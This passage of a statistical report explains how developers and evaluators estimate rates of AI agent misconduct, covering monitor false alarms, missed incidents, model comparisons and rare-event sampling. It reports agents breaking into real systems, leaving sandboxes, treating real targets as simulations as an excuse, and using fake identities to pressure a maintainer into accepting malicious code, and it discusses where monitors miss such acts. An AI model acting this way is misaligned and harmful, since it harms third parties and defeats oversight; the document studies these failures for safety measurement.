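where k is the number of incidents found and s is the sensitivity measured on m test cases. In the example, the three terms are 0.333, 0.025 and 0.004, so the small number of incidents accounts for 92% of the total. More test cases would hardly narrow the range, though the developer still needs some of them to correct the bias. With 1,000 incidents instead of three, the count would contribute only about 3%, and most of the uncertainty would come from the monitor. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts are a count of that size.

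### When false alarms outnumber incidents

A search also flags harmless episodes. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity and that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. Specificity, the share of harmless episodes that a search leaves unflagged, must be extremely high for a count of flags to be useful.

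Suppose 20 episodes are affected in a campaign of one million, a rate close to that in Anthropic's July count. The search has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 18 of them.

| Specificity | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 15% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 64% |

At 99.9% specificity, which would be excellent for most classifiers, the search returns 1,000 false flags and 18 real ones. Reporting the flagged share as the incident rate would overstate it about fiftyfold.

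Summary scores for monitors can hide this problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* rates monitors by multiplying sensitivity by specificity, so random guessing gives a score of 0.25. A monitor with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity scores 0.90, but in the invented campaign it would catch 19 real incidents and raise 50,000 false alarms. A monitor with 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity scores only 0.50, but it would catch 10 real incidents and raise 100 false alarms, few enough for a small team to check every flag. The score gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which is reasonable for comparing monitors on a balanced set of test cases but not for choosing one to search for rare incidents.

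In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a formula for a similar problem, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the true rate is p, the expected share of flagged episodes is

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented campaign, the flagged share is 1,018 in a million. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the formula correctly returns 20 per million. But if the analyst assumes a specificity of 99.91%, it returns 131 per million, and at 99.89% it returns an impossible −91. Even with the right specificity, the number of false flags would vary by chance by about 62 either way, more than three times the number of true flags. The analyst would need about 150 million episodes already known to be harmless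 to measure the specificity accurately enough to estimate the rate to within 5 per million.

For rare incidents, the practical approach is to have people check every flag. Once they remove the false ones, specificity is effectively 100%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to the simpler correction given earlier, the remaining flagged share divided by the sensitivity. This works only if there are few enough flags to check. Anthropic's classifiers for the public Claude models, for example, would have blocked all three July incidents, but they react to the instructions of a hacking exercise before the model does anything, and the company does not use them in hacking tests because they flag so much.

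The formula is more useful for common behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs and Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. If the grading had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% (an invented figure), the corrected rates would be 86% and 29%, so grading errors would matter little. For rarer behaviour, they could account for the whole result. Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.025% for reckless or dishonest acts excused as taking place in a simulation. Grading with a specificity of 99.975% would produce that rate even if there were no true cases.

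Anthropic relied heavily on language models as graders throughout its investigation. It designed and spot-checked these graders but could not verify all their outputs by hand. It advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions, but false flags can distort comparisons too. One Anthropic classifier looked for training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. It flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, a fall of about 40%. If 1.5% of harmless episodes were flagged in error at both stages (an invented figure) and the classifier missed nothing, the true rate would have fallen from 1.9% to 0.5%, or by about three quarters.

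*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to language-model judges and calculates intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the judge's measured error rates and the flagged share. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) does not need the error rates. The analyst takes the judge's rate over all episodes, has people label a random sample, and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels. Both methods suit behaviour that turns up regularly in a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand episodes. In a campaign with 20 affected episodes per million, a random sample of 2,000 would contain one only about 4% of the time, so people would almost never see the cases that the judge had missed.

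### Planting cases

The remaining unknown is sensitivity, and the most direct way to measure it is to run the search on known incidents. Testers can use recorded incidents, as in a back-test, or write synthetic transcripts of agents doing harm. The estimated sensitivity is the share of these cases that the search catches, with an exact interval around it. If the search caught all of 59 independent cases, that would show at the 95% level that its sensitivity is above 95%, by the same logic as the rule of three.

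The test should check whether each case reaches a person. OpenAI's monitoring has four automated layers before the human response: activation probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer sees only what the previous one passed on, and passes on 90% of the true incidents it sees (an invented figure), about 66% of true incidents reach a person. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those cases get through the later filters.

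The people who review flags at the end of the search also make mistakes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the flaws stayed in training for longer. Those warnings weren't about break-ins, but reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real incident may start dismissing the real ones too.

The main weakness of planted cases is their lack of realism. A synthetic break-in reflects its author's idea of a break-in, and the monitor's designers probably had similar ideas. Few people would have thought to write a 1,881-action transcript in which the agent describes the real internet as a simulation, whether sincerely or as an excuse. Fifty-nine variations on one invented attack are also closer to one test than to 59, just as repeated episodes of one task provide less information than separate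 tasks.

### Auditing what the search left unflagged

A random audit avoids the problem of realism because it uses the developer's real episodes. Staff closely read a random sample of the episodes that the search did not flag and count the incidents. They then divide that count by the fraction of unflagged episodes they sampled to estimate how many incidents the search missed.

In a hypothetical evaluation campaign, staff confirm 40 incidents among the flagged episodes. They then read a random 5% of the rest and find two more. Two divided by 0.05 is 40, so the search probably missed about as many incidents as it found, and its sensitivity is about 50%. But that estimate is based on only two incidents. The exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, and dividing both ends by 0.05 gives 5 to 144 missed incidents. The total could be from 45 to 184, and the sensitivity from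 22% to 89%.

An audit that finds nothing also leaves considerable doubt when incidents are as rare as Anthropic's. If staff read 5% of the 141,006 episodes, or about 7,050 transcripts, and found no incidents, the search could still have missed up to about 58, many times the three it found. To rule out three or more missed incidents at the 95% level, staff would have to read 63% of the unflagged episodes, and to rule out even one, 95%.

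Staff can get the same assurance from far fewer transcripts by sampling more heavily where incidents are possible. Suppose again that only 2,000 of the episodes had an open route to the internet (an invented figure) and that the rest were certainly sealed. Finding nothing in a random half of those 2,000 would rule out five or more missed incidents, and staff would read 1,000 transcripts instead of 7,050. If staff sample several groups at different rates, they can estimate the total by dividing the number of incidents found in each group by the fraction of that group they sampled, then adding the results. This approach depends on sorting the episodes correctly. If some of the "sealed" episodes had a route after all, the audit would miss any incidents in them, just as the original search might have.

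Auditors may miss incidents too. If they recognise only 80% of the incidents they read, the estimate of 40 missed incidents rises to 50. A second AI model is a cheaper auditor than a person, but it may misclassify an episode for the same reason the monitor did. So people should read at least some of the sample, preferably without knowing how the monitor classified each episode.

Audits also address a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged in its first account of the monitoring system. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that the company could not yet confidently measure how often the system missed misbehaviour in real traffic. In October, OpenAI said its evaluation of the system included audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

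### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture works on incidents too. If one search finds a incidents, another finds b, and c of them appear in both, the estimated total is

N = a × b / c.

If the first search finds *a* incidents, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then *c/b* estimates the first search's sensitivity, and dividing *a* by it estimates the total number of incidents. In an invented example, the searches find 30 and 24 incidents with 18 in common, so the estimated total is 30 / (18/24) = 40. Together they found 36, so both searches missed about four.

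The estimate requires the searches to be independent, meaning that an incident missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. This condition fails when both searches tend to miss the same kinds of incidents. In an invented example, 50 of 100 incidents are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each of two searches finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 50. About 41 incidents turn up in both searches, so together they find 59. The formula estimates a total of 61, which implies that the searches missed only two incidents, when they actually missed 41.

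Anthropic's September scan found the same four break-ins as its earlier searches, so the formula gives a total of four, with none missed. But the company designed the scan with those four in mind. The overlap shows that the scan could find similar break-ins, but it provides little evidence about other kinds. OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every conversation that employees had independently flagged has the same weakness. Employees may notice only the obvious cases, which a monitor would also catch easily.

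Two searches are more likely to be independent if they use different methods. Anthropic's back-tests suggest pairing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that ignores it, since the Mythos 5 incident was recognised only without the reasoning and the research model incident only with it. But if each version tends to catch what the other misses, the overlap will be too small and the formula will overestimate the total. With only a handful of incidents, the overlap may be zero, and then the formula gives no answer.

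## How can model versions be compared when they were tested differently?

Even after correction for missed incidents, an incident count depends on which models the developer ran. Of the six affected episodes in Anthropic's July count, four involved Opus 4.7, one Mythos 5 and one an internal research model, but Anthropic did not publish the number of episodes per model. If Opus 4.7 ran in 120,000 episodes and the research model in 1,000 (both invented figures), their rates would be 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 1,000. Opus 4.7 would then have the lower rate despite having more affected episodes, and the pooled rate of 1 in 23,501 would differ from both.

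Versions differ in the tasks they attempt, the time they get, the safeguards around them and how closely people read their logs. Each difference can make a newer model look better or worse than an older one even when the two behave alike.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 episodes

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a rare case with public denominators for individual models. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI ran seven models through a hacking exercise on two practice networks, one existing and one new. It had switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity, and deliberately given the agents internet access. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic, and contained the incident within about an hour.

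In the worst incident in the logs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 episodes. Mythos 5 ran in 43 episodes and took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 episodes. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in nine episodes, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 episodes.

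| Model | Affected episodes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The interval for the pooled rate contains none of the three observed rates above it. The pooled rate also depends on how many episodes AISI ran on each model. With twice as many Mythos 5 episodes at the same rate, the pooled rate would have been 11.5%.

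The third row has the same problem, since it pools five models. AISI did not name them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and they averaged about nine episodes each. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine episodes without one, so a clean record that short does not show that a model is less prone to them.

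### Could chance explain the difference?

Fisher's exact test suits small tables like this one. Suppose Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to go out of bounds. Then the ten affected episodes are a random draw from the 78 that the two models ran, and the chance that exactly x of them belong to Mythos 5 is

P(x) = C(43, x) × C(35, 10 − x) / C(78, 10).

This gives 1.6% for nine and 0.15% for ten, or 1.7% together. Adding the splits in the other direction that are at least as improbable as the observed one gives a two-sided p-value of 2.0%, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. For Mythos 5 against all six other models (9 of 43 against 1 of 79), the p-value is about 0.03%. Mythos 5 was singled out only after the results were in, but multiplying by seven to allow for picking the worst of seven models still gives only 0.2%.

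For GPT-5.6 Sol against the five unnamed models the p-value is 44%, so the data give no reason to rank it below them.

Fisher's test assumes that the episodes are independent, and these were not. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Pignati (2026) explains in *Not an Isolated Case* that many episodes ran at the same time, and that an early agent left an access token for its GitHub account in a public place, where agents in other episodes found it and used the account. OpenAI (2026) reports a link between companies as well, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token exposed by another developer's agent.

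Such links could easily weaken the result. If two of Mythos 5's nine affected episodes would have stayed harmless without material left by earlier agents, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol becomes 7 of 43 against 1 of 35, and the p-value rises from 2% to 7%. Links could also strengthen the result. If GPT-5.6 Sol would have done nothing wrong without the borrowed token, the comparison becomes 9 of 43 against 0 of 35, and the p-value falls to 0.3%. This second case is less likely, because the model also registered accounts with outside services and exposed a malicious server to the internet, and neither action obviously required the token.

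iTnews reports that Mythos 5 independently exposed its attack tools in four episodes through public tunnelling services, which make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in its one affected episode, and the behaviour seems to have arisen separately each time. The difference between four of 43 and one of 35 has a p-value of 37%.

Counting actions instead of episodes would hide all this. Treating 17 actions against two as independent events gives a one-sided p-value of 0.16%, about a tenth of the figure for episodes. But the actions can't be assumed to be independent, because a single agent can take any number of them.

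The models may also have faced different mixes of tasks. On one network, according to Pignati, the agent started inside the target. On the other it first had to break in, and in several episodes on that harder network the prompt wrongly put the real entry point out of bounds. AISI's post does not break down the networks or the faulty prompts by model. If Mythos 5 received more than its share of these impossible tasks, part of its 20.9% is due to the prompts, though probably not all of it, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions to solve the task as intended.

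There is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was worse than the other models in this exercise, but poor evidence of how much worse. AISI wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely" such behaviour is in other contexts.

### One model that stopped

In July, Anthropic compared three of its models on much less evidence, just three incidents. Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation, and the research model, the newest, stopped. Anthropic called this pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but said that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more testing to be confident. In the same post, Anthropic still listed the newest model's decision to stop among its reasons for cautious optimism.

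One of the six affected episodes, the newest model's, ended with the model stopping because it had recognised a real target. If all six had been equally likely to end that way, there would still be a one in six chance that the one that did was the newest model's. The result therefore gives little reason for optimism about that model, and the caution was right.

By September, Anthropic had restarted the research model from points in the record and found that it usually kept attacking. Anthropic wrote that the original outcome "may have been a lucky" one. The order of the other two models did not fit the July pattern either. Anthropic was now most worried about Mythos 5, while the older model, Opus 4.7, became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

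Models from different companies are no easier to compare. In a test that Irregular had misconfigured, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Opus 4.7 made a very similar mistake, but OpenAI did not report the number of episodes, so outsiders can't tell which company's models are more prone to it.

### Comparing two rates with a handful of incidents

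For rare incidents in large campaigns, the usual tool is the conditional binomial test. Suppose an old version ran n₁ episodes and a new one n₂, both with the same rate r, and that their incident counts k₁ and k₂ follow Poisson distributions. Once we know the total k = k₁ + k₂, the unknown r cancels out:

P(k₁ given k) = C(k, k₁) × [n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)]^k₁ × [n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)]^k₂.

If the versions are equally risky, the probability that an incident came from the old campaign equals that campaign's share of all the episodes.

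Suppose the old version had 3 incidents in 100,000 episodes and the new one had none in 40,000. The old version ran 5/7 of the episodes, so if the two versions were equally safe, the chance that all three incidents would occur in the old version's episodes is (5/7)³ = 0.36. A developer could accurately report that incidents had dropped to zero, but this would not by itself show that the new version was safer.

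The same formula gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. With all three incidents in the old campaign, the new version's rate could be from zero to six times the old one. The new version would need about 171,000 episodes without an incident to bring the probability down from 0.36 to 0.05. When the campaigns are equal in size, the probability is ½ raised to the power of the number of old incidents, so the old version must have had at least five incidents for the probability to fall below 5% when the new version has none.

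To account for differences in search quality, the analyst multiplies each version's number of episodes by the coverage and sensitivity of its search before calculating the shares. If the search of the logs was twice as sensitive for the new version as for the old one, the new version's 40,000 episodes count as 80,000, and the probability falls from 0.36 to 0.17. Ignoring an improvement in monitoring therefore makes the new version look worse than it should, because its incidents were more likely to be detected.

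### Putting versions on the same tasks

When model versions were tested on different tasks, the best remedy is to test them all on the same ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI after the incident, using eight models and 100 simulated scenarios, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its episodes, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

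Giving model versions the same tasks does not guarantee that they are tested under the same conditions. In 153 of its 200 episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of room for text before the planned end. Its 8% rate could have been higher if those episodes had finished. Even on the same tasks, the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute the models' lower rates to better alignment.

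Older tests often gave models unequal time limits. On a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, AISI gave some models up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and others only 10 million. Models kept making progress as the budget grew. An incident that tends to happen late in an episode might appear only in the models with the larger budget, so a fair comparison requires cutting every episode off at the smaller budget.

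If rerunning the old version is impossible, the analyst can standardise both versions' incident rates to the same mix of tasks, as epidemiologists adjust for age when they compare death rates in a young town and an old one. For example, a new version could be half as risky as the old one on both safer and more dangerous tasks, but have more incidents overall because its developer tested it mostly on the dangerous ones.

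| Tasks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 8 in 80,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Unsolvable | 20 in 20,000 | 40 in 80,000 |
| All | 28 in 100,000 | 41 in 100,000 |
| Standardised to equal shares | 55 per 100,000 | 27.5 per 100,000 |

Direct standardisation, used in the last row, takes the rate for each kind of task and averages them with weights from a common mix:

standardised rate = Σ (share of task type in the common mix) × (rate for that type).

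If solvable tasks made up 99% of the common mix, the ratio between the versions would stay the same in this example, but about nine tenths of the new version's figure would depend on a single incident.

With so few incidents, indirect standardisation is usually safer. The analyst applies the old version's rates to the new version's tasks to calculate the expected number of incidents. Here that number is 2 + 80 = 82, and the new version had 41, so the ratio of observed to expected incidents is 0.5. This method doesn't need separate rates for the new version, but it does need enough incidents from the old version to estimate the old version's rates.

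Neither method can compare versions whose tasks do not overlap at all. Differences in safeguards are even harder to handle, because reweighting tasks cannot correct for them. A model with its classifiers switched off is in effect a different system from the same model with them on, so an evaluator should count the two separately.

### Partial pooling

An analyst with several models and little data on each could give every model its own rate, which is noisy, or give them all the pooled rate, which describes none of them. Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the models' true rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly where there is least data. In a simple version,

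estimate = (m × pooled rate + affected episodes) / (m + episodes),

where m is the number of episodes that the common experience is worth. A full analysis estimates m from how much the models differ.

With an invented m of 20 and AISI's pooled rate of 8.2%, the estimate for Mythos 5 falls from 20.9% to 16.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rises from 2.9% to 4.8%. A model with no affected episodes in nine has an estimate of 5.7%, so it ranks as riskier than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did misbehave. This ranking looks odd in a table but is defensible as a forecast, because nine episodes are too few to move the estimate far from the average.

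The method depends on having no particular reason, before seeing the counts, to expect one model to differ from the others. It fits poorly if one model had different safety training, and seven models are too few to estimate m well in any case. A developer could also use it to make a bad model look safer by pooling it with good ones, since their lower average will always pull its estimate down. Reports should therefore show each model's raw count beside its pooled estimate.

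### How much old evidence counts after a fix

A developer usually changes something after an incident and then has to decide how much to count the episodes from the old version. In 2000 the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen described a "power prior", which gives old data a weight d between 0 and 1. The old episodes are ignored when d = 0 and count in full when d = 1. If the old version had k₀ incidents in n₀ episodes, the new version's count starts at d × k₀ incidents in d × n₀ episodes.

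The next table applies this to the invented example, in which the new version ran 40,000 episodes, all clean, and the old version ran 100,000. The 95% upper limits are per 100,000 episodes and use a uniform prior. The last column shows the hypothetical case in which the old version was also clean.

| Weight on old episodes | Estimate (incidents/episodes) | Upper limit, 3 old incidents | Upper limit, no old incidents |
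|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

Starting again after three incidents lowers the estimated rate but raises the upper limit, because it discards 100,000 mostly harmless episodes. With ten old incidents, starting again would have lowered the upper limit instead, since the limit at full weight would have been 12.1. A developer that can choose the weight after seeing the counts can pick whichever column or figure makes it look best, so it should fix the weight beforehand.

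No formula gives the right value of d, but the type of fix can help a developer choose it. The old incident rate among exposed episodes still applies after the developer closes a network route, but after retraining, only the old share of episodes that were exposed still applies. A developer that logs exposure can weight these two quantities separately instead of discounting all the old data.

The worst approach is to delete the three incidents as "repaired" but keep the 100,000 episodes. Adding the new episodes would then seem to justify an upper limit of 2.1 per 100,000, as if the old version had never failed. Reliability engineers instead use a fix effectiveness factor, the share of a fault's rate that a repair removes. If a repair removes 70% (again an invented figure), the old rate of 3 per 100,000 falls to 0.9, and 40,000 episodes have a 70% chance of producing no incidents. If it removes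 nothing, the chance is still 30%, so the clean result is only 2.3 times as likely with the successful repair as with no improvement.

Luck also makes fixes look more effective than they are. Suppose every version averages one incident per campaign and the developer intervenes only after a campaign with three. The next campaign will have fewer than three incidents 92% of the time, even if the intervention did nothing.

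### Should the count start again?

Suppose a regulator asks the developer to show with 95% confidence that the new version's rate is below 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 100,000 episodes without an incident, so the 40,000 episodes are far too few. A single incident would raise the requirement to about 158,000 episodes. Even a version with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of the limit, would have only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 episodes without an incident.

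The main argument against starting again with each version is the amount of testing it requires. At ten hours per episode, about the length of Anthropic's shortest affected episodes, 100,000 episodes would take a million hours of agent time. A developer that replaced its model after every 40,000 episodes could never show a rate below 7.5 per 100,000, however safe its models were. If it halved the weight of old evidence at each release, its total would never exceed the equivalent of 80,000 episodes. It would need to keep at least 60% of the weight each time to reach 100,000. Starting again also lets a developer escape a bad record by renaming a model it has hardly changed.

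However, models can change abruptly between versions, sometimes for the worse. On the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used, the share of episodes with an attempted delivery rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although the last figure is hard to interpret because that model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. It would have been a mistake to assume from GPT-5.5's result that later versions would behave the same way. AISI made a similar mistake with its own tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

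The case for ignoring an earlier version's test record is strongest when that record is clean, because a more capable successor may do things its predecessor could not, and weakest when the record is bad, because the developer then benefits from ignoring it. A regulator could reasonably disregard the predecessor's clean episodes but presume that its incidents could recur until the new version has enough clean episodes under the same conditions. This approach would overestimate the incident rate on average, which is tolerable when deciding whether to release a model but not when forecasting how many incidents it will cause.

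## Can a rare failure be estimated without waiting for it to happen?

A count of k incidents has a standard error of about √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k. Reducing that to 10% takes 100 incidents, and at a true rate of p per episode, 100 incidents take about 100/p episodes. For a rate of 1 in 47,002, that is 4.7 million episodes, or 33 times as many as in Anthropic's July campaign. At ten hours per episode, the agents would work for 47 million hours, and with an open internet connection they would break into about 100 organisations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a one-in-a-billion event this precisely would take about 100 billion runs.

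Physicists and financial analysts have long estimated the probability of rare events without waiting for them, and in 2026 several research groups adapted their methods to language models. The methods all make the failure happen more often under controlled conditions, then adjust the estimate to account for the increase.

### Breaking an incident into stages

The simplest method uses the rule for conditional probabilities:

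P(incident) = P(risky situation) × P(harm, given that situation).

The share of exposed episodes, discussed earlier, is one example of the first factor. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 episodes leaves the agent with an unreachable target and an open network, and that 1 in 100 of those ends in a break-in (both figures are invented). The incident rate is then 1 in 100,000, and measuring it directly with a relative error of about 10% would take ten million episodes. A developer could instead run 200,000 episodes to get about 200 such situations, then restart the agent from them about 20,000 times in total to get about 200 break-ins. Each factor would have a relative error of about 7%, and their product an error of about 10%. The restarts are shorter than full episodes, and the developer can run them in a simulation where a break-in harms nobody. But if most of the risk comes from a few of the 200 situations,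 the error will be larger, because restarts from the same situation tend to end the same way.

Anthropic studied its incidents using restarts of this kind, known as resampling. It restarted its internal research model from action 1,238, where the model had originally stopped attacking, and let it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of restarts.

That figure is hard to convert into the probability that an episode ends harmlessly. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, 43% of episodes would stop within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if the model tends to stick to its first decision, most episodes might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

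The rate also depends heavily on details of the situation. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task's scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A developer can multiply such a rate by the situation's frequency only if they know how often that exact situation comes up.

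Restarts from a recorded incident have another bias, because the transcript already contains the model's earlier misconduct. Anthropic warns that a restarted model may simply continue that misconduct. In restarts of several turns, another Claude model also had to invent the replies of the computers under attack, which may differ from what real machines would have returned.

Each model began Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise from scratch, so none inherited earlier misconduct. Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting a backdoored package and breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5.1 took at least one such action in 33% of 150 runs, close to the 31% for Opus 5 and far below the 82% for Mythos 5. Chance could explain little of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, because the exact interval around 82% is about 75% to 88%. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by only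 a few runs.

These are conditional rates, not incident rates. The automated auditor tried to draw out harm, which probably raised them, and Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in deployment. If they arose in a hypothetical 1 in 2,000 episodes, the 82% rate would imply an incident rate of about 1 in 2,400, but if they arose in a hypothetical 1 in 200,000, it would imply about 1 in 240,000. Even the ratio between two models' rates carries over to deployment only if both models encounter such conditions equally often, and a model that solves more of its tasks may encounter them less often.

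The simulation may also have encouraged the harm. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly treated something about its surroundings as fake. Other simulated scenarios gave very different results. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs of one scenario, but in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs, so the scenario could at least detect a model that would attack.

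### Importance sampling

Another approach is importance sampling. Evaluators sample from a less safe copy of the model, which fails often, and weight each failure by how much less likely it was under the original.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all failing responses. Multiplying and dividing by q(x), the probability that the less safe copy writes the same response, changes nothing:

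P = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the copy. With n responses x₁ to xₙ from the copy, the estimate is therefore

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Both probabilities are easy to compute for any one response, because a language model assigns a probability to each token and the probability of the response is the product of those token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every failure that the original can.

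Suppose the copy writes 1,000 responses and 200 of them are failures (the numbers are invented). The original model was 1,000 times less likely to write 150 of these, so each has a weight of 0.001. It was 5,000 times less likely to write the other 50, so each of those has a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16, and dividing by the 1,000 responses gives an estimated failure rate of 0.00016, or 1 in 6,250. The relative standard error is about 7%. Direct sampling would need about 1.3 million responses for the same precision.

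Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made their less safe copies by steering. They recorded a model's internal signals on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's signals as it generated text. They kept the copy close to the original, partly by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the weight stops changing.

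Angell and colleagues first tested five open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 samples per question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. With steering, 1,000 samples per question mostly reproduced the rates from those 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that steering reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and that they could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

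The check is weakest at that end of the range. A rate of 1 in 10,000 produces an average of one failure in 10,000 direct samples, and the exact interval around a single failure runs from 0.03 to 5.6 failures. Angell and colleagues excluded questions with no directly observed failure from the comparison, so their lower estimates are unconfirmed. One of these was 5 in a trillion, for Phi-4's response to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate for a reworded version was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Even if the lower figure is far off, the rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts, let alone for a large volume of real use.

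Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate separately. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. A model assigns that token a probability at each step, even when it writes a different one, so adding up these probabilities over ordinary texts gives an accurate reference value even if the token never appears. The researchers retrained a copy of the model to favour the event, rather than steering it, and penalised the copy for departing too far from the original. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

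An estimate can be more efficient than direct sampling and still be imprecise. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, Yang and colleagues used 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to detect whether a new version has halved the rate.

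Dorman and colleagues' method does not need a separate copy. It repeatedly cuts a text at some point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours rare texts. They used it to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, but it found none. Small edits work poorly when there are almost no intermediate texts between an ordinary story and the rare one.

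### Splitting promising runs

Multilevel splitting extends the two-stage calculation to many stages. It needs a score that measures how close a run has come to failure. If L₁ to L₅ are rising levels of that score and L₅ is the failure itself, then

P(L₅) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₂) × P(L₄ | L₃) × P(L₅ | L₄).

Suppose one in ten runs at each stage reaches the next level (again an invented figure). An analyst starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach L₁, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and lets the copies continue with fresh randomness. Repeating this at every level takes about 5,000 partial runs and gives an estimate of a 1 in 100,000 probability with a relative error of about 21%. Direct sampling would need 2.2 million full runs for the same precision. The calculation assumes that the copies quickly become independent and that the score measures real progress. If most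 break-ins come from runs that look harmless until the last moment, the method discards those runs early.

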